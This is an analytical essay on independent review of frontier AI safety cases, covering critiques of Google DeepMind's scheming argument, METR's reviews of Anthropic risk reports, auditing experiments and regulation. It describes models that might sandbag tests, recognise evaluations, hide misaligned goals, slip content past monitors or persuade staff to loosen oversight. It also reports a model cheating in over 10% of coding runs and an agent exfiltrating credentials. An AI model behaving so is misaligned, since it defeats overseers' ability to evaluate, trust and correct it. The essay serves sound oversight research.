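The reviewers went through the argument element by element and listed 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already named. Their search doubled the list, so the company's search was not complete by the standard that independent searches should find little new. The overlap formula does not apply here because the reviewers had read the company's doubts before writing their own.

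The company's ten doubts all concern human oversight or the tests. Six of the new doubts concern higher levels of the argument, namely the wording of the top claim and whether a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. For example, a prompt might tell the model what it would otherwise have to work out about its situation, or a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight.

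If either ability could be enough, the developer has to show that the model lacks both. With independent 10% chances that the tests have underestimated each ability, the chance that the argument fails then rises from 1% (the model has both) to 19% (it has at least one):

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

The reviewers found further doubts by modeling the system as eleven components, including the language model's memory, its tools, the monitoring and the people who approve its work. Google DeepMind's tests covered mainly one component, the language model. In real use, the language model could learn about its surroundings over many sessions, or combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. The rest of the system would then supply some of the awareness and stealth that the language model lacked in the tests.

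When the reviewers mapped the risk pathways, they also found ways harm could occur without scheming. They described three scenarios that begin with an employee's mistake, and rated all three moderately plausible unless the company has additional safeguards. In one, a researcher tests an AI agent in an environment with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access, and the agent copies credentials to an outside computer.

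About three months later, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by Claude models that began with a mistake similar to one in the scenario, though at a different company and with far less harm. This similarity supports mapping pathways independently more strongly than the length of the reviewers' list does.

### Do accidents refute a claim about misaligned AI?

Google DeepMind's case includes the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Its argument that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth depends on this. The reviewers answer with two accidents:

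- **CrowdStrike, July 2024.** A faulty update from this security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
- **Knight Capital, August 2012.** Faulty trading software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Nobody in either company needed stealth. One bad change got past the ordinary checks and reached a system that could do great damage.

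Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the minimum at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The Knight Capital example does not meet their own definition, but the CrowdStrike example does, and it is enough to refute the claim as worded.

It is a weaker objection to the narrower idea that a model needs stealth to cause severe harm *on purpose*. Companies make enormous numbers of changes and very few cause disasters, so we can't infer much from two accidents about how often a saboteur would succeed. A saboteur might also need several attempts, and would have to avoid suspicion after the first. But a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless one, so a model that only needs to get one plausible mistake through review may not need exceptional stealth.

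The reviewers mention a more relevant example only briefly, in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after Jérôme Kerviel, a fairly junior trader, hid enormous unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He did this under ordinary oversight, and he was not among the world's most skilled deceivers. Because he hid the bets deliberately, the objection that accidents are irrelevant doesn't apply to this case, although a human trader is still an imperfect guide to an AI model.

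### What the tests showed

The reviewers also judged how strongly Google DeepMind's test results supported its claims, using five verbal grades from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They avoided numbers because the estimates would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
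| The tests measure the right ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools, even if it understood its situation well.

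The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's claim, one on covering up tracks and one on getting forbidden content past a monitor. They considered two others weak evidence against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

The two people who did this work found the exercise useful for examining the evidence from different angles, but did not find the grades directly useful. That seems right, because a developer can learn what to fix from a finding like "nine of the eleven tests are nearly the same" but not from a grade of "weak".

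The reviewers declined to assess overall confidence in the case. They thought such an assessment was most useful once an argument was logically sound and its defeaters had been addressed, and neither was true here. This follows Assurance 2.0 and avoids attaching a reassuring percentage to a broken argument. But a board may have to decide before the argument is repaired, and would want to know whether the unresolved doubt is closer to 5% or 50%. The reviewers suggested that developers at least name the weakest parts of their case, which would help a little.

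### Three counter-cases

A list of 20 doubts does not explain how they fit together. The reviewers therefore also wrote three counter-cases, which do not have to show that the system is dangerous, only that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They argue that:

- **The tests cannot carry the conclusion.** Google DeepMind did not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly. The tests also observe behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and does not act on it.
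- **The company relies on human oversight that it does not describe.** The case does not say who reviews the model's work or who can stop it. AI models can also produce more output than people can check, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.
- **Testing the product is not enough.** The company also needs assurance about its procedures and its organisation. Otherwise a later version may differ from the one it tested, somebody may tamper with the testing software, or managers may weaken the oversight to save money.

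The last of these would have been hard to find by examining the argument box by box, because it concerns a kind of evidence the case does not contain.

Counter-cases have a weakness of their own, which is that they are much easier to win than safety cases. The first one consists of six arguments, and any one of them is meant to be enough if it is strong. Suppose that each has only a 20% chance of being right and that they are independent. The chance that at least one is right is then 74%:

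1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.74

This is fair to the extent that the developer has the burden of proof. But some of the six objections apply to a whole method. One is that safety-critical industries often need to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can do by testing a system from the outside. That objection applies to every AI model, so a reader who wants to know about Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular learns more from the overlap between the awareness tests. Reviewers could help by marking which objections the developer could answer by improving the case and which would count against any case of its type.

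### Was a research paper held to the standard of a product release?

The reviewers say they applied the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind wanted its paper to meet that standard. The official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the paper, but the company describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework.

Some of the criticisms depend heavily on this choice. The reviewers expected a hazard log, numerical risk targets and a criticality rating, which few research papers would contain. They acknowledge that these gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to Google DeepMind. Other criticisms apply to a research paper just as much. The top claim covers all severe harm but the text discusses only scheming, and a claim labelled "threat modelling and examples" has no worked examples to support it.

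Google DeepMind had limited involvement. It clarified the intended top claim before the project started and could comment on a draft. The published review includes no reply from the company, so readers cannot see which of the ten new doubts it would accept. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case quickly, on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it.

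### METR agrees with the conclusion but not the argument

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly and with much more access. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the organisation agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It thought that Anthropic had underweighted two doubts:

- **Reasoning that the model does not write down.** Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have to plan without leaving traces in its written reasoning, and that this was very unlikely. METR replied that training could have taught the model to keep quiet about bad motives, so that it would not need a plan.
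- **Recognising tests.** The model might have learned to tell tests from real use without ever mentioning it, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic initially answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

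The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), came out in March and covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and agreed or mostly agreed with Anthropic about all eight risk pathways. But METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

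One reason was that METR knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR took this as a sign that the assessment could miss things, not as a sign of a hidden plan. It drew a similar lesson when Anthropic told it privately that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems. These had probably made the model look better at such tasks than it was, so METR worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

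METR also found that Anthropic had left out the assumption that no other AI company uses Claude on a large scale with poorer safeguards. If one does, the argument that Claude would not sabotage research at other AI companies is much weaker. METR wanted Anthropic to state the assumption so that readers would know to reconsider the argument if such a company appeared.

The sharpest disagreement came in May, over whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees said whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with it:

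- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 49% chance.
- Five people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and not with the others, which could push the results in one direction.
- Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up.

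METR added that a model incapable of full automation could still be dangerous, since one that only carried out the experiments could speed up AI research enormously. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the report's conclusion, because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field.

This kind of agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR believed Anthropic's conclusion but did not find Anthropic's argument for it sufficient. The extra evidence came partly from public use, and nobody has such evidence when deciding whether to release a model. METR also said in March that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. A board that reads only "the reviewer agreed" would miss this, so reviewers should say separately, as METR does, whether they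 accept the conclusion and whether the developer's own evidence supports it.

### Who sees the evidence, and who can publish it?

| METR's review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, answers to a checklist, one structured employee interview | Check the text before publication; it changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
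| May 2026 | Non-public details of the survey and of internal monitoring | Redact or veto; it redacted nothing |
| October 2026 | The internal version of the August report, and nothing else | Redact or veto; it redacted nothing |
| November 2026 | The private report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information |

The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively lightweight, and they expect future work to have different terms. By then, Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

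Giving reviewers more access has not always let readers see more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

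Anyone can check the review of Google DeepMind's case against the published paper, but the reviewers saw little that the public could not. METR saw far more, so readers have to trust its judgement on the parts they cannot see. A second evaluator with the same access would help readers assess that judgement, especially if it reached its own view before reading METR's.

A veto is a more serious problem than redaction, because readers would never know about a review the company had blocked. There is no sign that Anthropic has used its veto on METR, and METR wants to limit the company to redactions in future. In its April update, Anthropic said it would ask reviewers who had seen the redacted passages to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR had judged the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report justified, although it thought Anthropic could have published some information from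 one of them.

Who can request a review also matters. The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers over the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. If the developer chooses the reviewer, the subject and the timing, it can avoid scrutiny of the awkward parts of its safety case without vetoing anything.

### How many flaws do reviewers catch?

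METR's experience with the survey of Anthropic's staff suggests that a reviewer's access to documents can matter as much as its skill. In March, METR criticised Anthropic's summary of the survey, but wrote that all five people with worrying answers had changed them after the follow-up. It then received a document with details of the follow-ups, and by late April it knew that one of the five had not directly answered.

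A proper measurement of how many flaws reviewers miss would use planted flaws. Suppose an organiser secretly adds 10 flaws to a safety case, and reviewers find 6 of them along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60% of the real flaws too, so the case had about 20 and about 8 remain. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI safety cases, and no good figure for how often two review teams reach the same verdict on the same case.

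Researchers have trained AI models to have a hidden bias and asked human or AI auditors to find it. In the best-known exercise, by Anthropic researchers and others in 2025, three of four human teams succeeded. METR was not very impressed by such results, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. It wanted to know whether auditors would catch something rare or sophisticated. The same doubt would apply to flaws planted in safety cases, since an organiser can only plant the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of.

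METR has recommended a related test of Anthropic's checks, in which people would deliberately try to get bad behaviour past the monitoring, the scans of training tasks and the code reviews. This would show how often each check catches bad behaviour, which is more informative than a record of having found nothing.

AI models can review safety cases too. Anthropic's August report includes a section of about two pages labeled as Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model could be very good at catching a miscounted survey answer or two claims that contradict each other, but it is a poor judge of whether Claude can deceive its examiners. METR recommends using several different models for important checks and having people verify the results. Using several models guards against one model's blind spots, though models from different companies may still share some.

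### Writing down what would change the verdict

A reviewer who simply writes "acceptable" gives later readers little to work with. In Assurance 2.0, the evaluator writes a sentencing statement, named after the judgement that ends a trial. It records how the evaluator understands the system and the argument, which doubts they explored, and what evidence would change their verdict. A short one for the seven-day claim could look like this:

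- **Understanding:** the developer detects a new kind of attack within a day, revises its safety case within five, and switches off its own servers within one more. The claim does not cover stolen copies of the model.
- **Doubts explored:** late detection, staff shared between the three tasks, and managers who ignore the shutdown protocol.
- **Verdict:** not accepted, because the doubt about detection is still open.
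- **What would change it:** monitors catching, within a day, most of a series of realistic attacks that only the organisers knew about.

Anyone who disputes the statement can now point to where they disagree. If a new kind of attack appears later, readers can check whether the evaluator considered anything like it. The statement would be better if it also listed what the evaluator did not have time to examine.

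A sentencing statement shows what the evaluator understood, but somebody else usually makes the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) proposes a way to check the decision-maker's understanding. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers are under pressure to move quickly and increasingly use AI to write their documents. A company could then have a coherent safety case that nobody there really understands.

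The method has two parts. The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough. It has to show that the argument is consistent and based on evidence, that its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision, and that it either fits with outside knowledge or explains why it does not. The seven-day argument, for example, makes the simplifying assumption that every attack has a clear starting point from which to count the days.

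The second part, the Personal Understanding Statement, is a small safety case whose top claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to decide. It covers the decision, the way people have framed it, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each of these four subjects, the decision-maker has to be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes 20 combinations to test. They also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters.

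An examiner could test prediction simply by asking a board member how long an attack could continue if detection took 30 days instead of one. A member who understands the argument will say 36 days, while one who has read only the summary may say seven.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. Executives could also learn the answers in advance. Even so, requiring executives to list what they do not understand would make it harder for them to claim later that the documents had misled them.

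### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, a law passed the same year, applies to large developers of frontier models. They treat the main parts of a review differently:

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
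| Justification | Explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, including safety margins | Publish summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Failure conditions | Describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold | Describe what would trigger an update to the company's safety framework |
| Independent checks | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |

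The EU code is closer to what a safety case reviewer would want, because it requires developers to describe what could make their argument invalid sooner than expected. This addresses a weakness in Google DeepMind's case. According to the reviewers, that case was meant to cover the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but the company did not tie this limit to any measurable result.

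Under the code, a company does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The first exception depends on a judgement of similarity. METR disagreed with Anthropic on such a judgement, doubting that Opus 4.6 was close enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be strong evidence.

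American companies have also made voluntary promises. Anthropic says that it and others signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an evaluator does not settle how much the evaluator will see or whether it can publish its findings.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a test for whether the search for doubts was thorough enough. The code at least makes outside evaluation the normal expectation, but under SB 53 a company could meet the disclosure requirement by truthfully reporting that it used no outside evaluators.
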